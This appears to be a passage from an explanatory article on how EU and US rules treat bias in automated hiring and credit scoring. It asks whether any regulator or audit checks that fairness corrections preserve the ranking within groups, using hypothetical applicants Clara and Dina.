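The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that rank job applicants, judge creditworthiness or decide university admissions as high-risk, and requires their developers to examine the data for bias. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. That permission concerns data protection and doesn't authorise scoring people differently by ethnic origin. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed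 postponing them to as late as December 2027.

Clara might have more success with data protection law. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In 2025 it added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. Clara could ask how a system had used her data, but this right does not extend to seeing Dina's data or learning why Dina ranked higher.

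### Does any regulator check the order?

No regulator or technical standard appears to require checking whether a fairness correction has preserved the order within groups. The usual American test is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, which compares groups' selection rates and treats a rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. For tools that produce scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the overall median. In the first example, both corrections put one man and one woman above the median, so an audit would give the same result whether Clara or Dina came first.

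The closest existing requirement is also in the Uniform Guidelines. If ranking applicants by score has a greater adverse impact than passing or failing them, an employer needs evidence that justifies the ranking. The evidence must show that higher scorers do better at the job, which is more useful to know than whether a correction has kept an earlier order. But the requirement applies to the test as a whole, not to each group separately, and the EEOC plans to withdraw the guidance that contains it.
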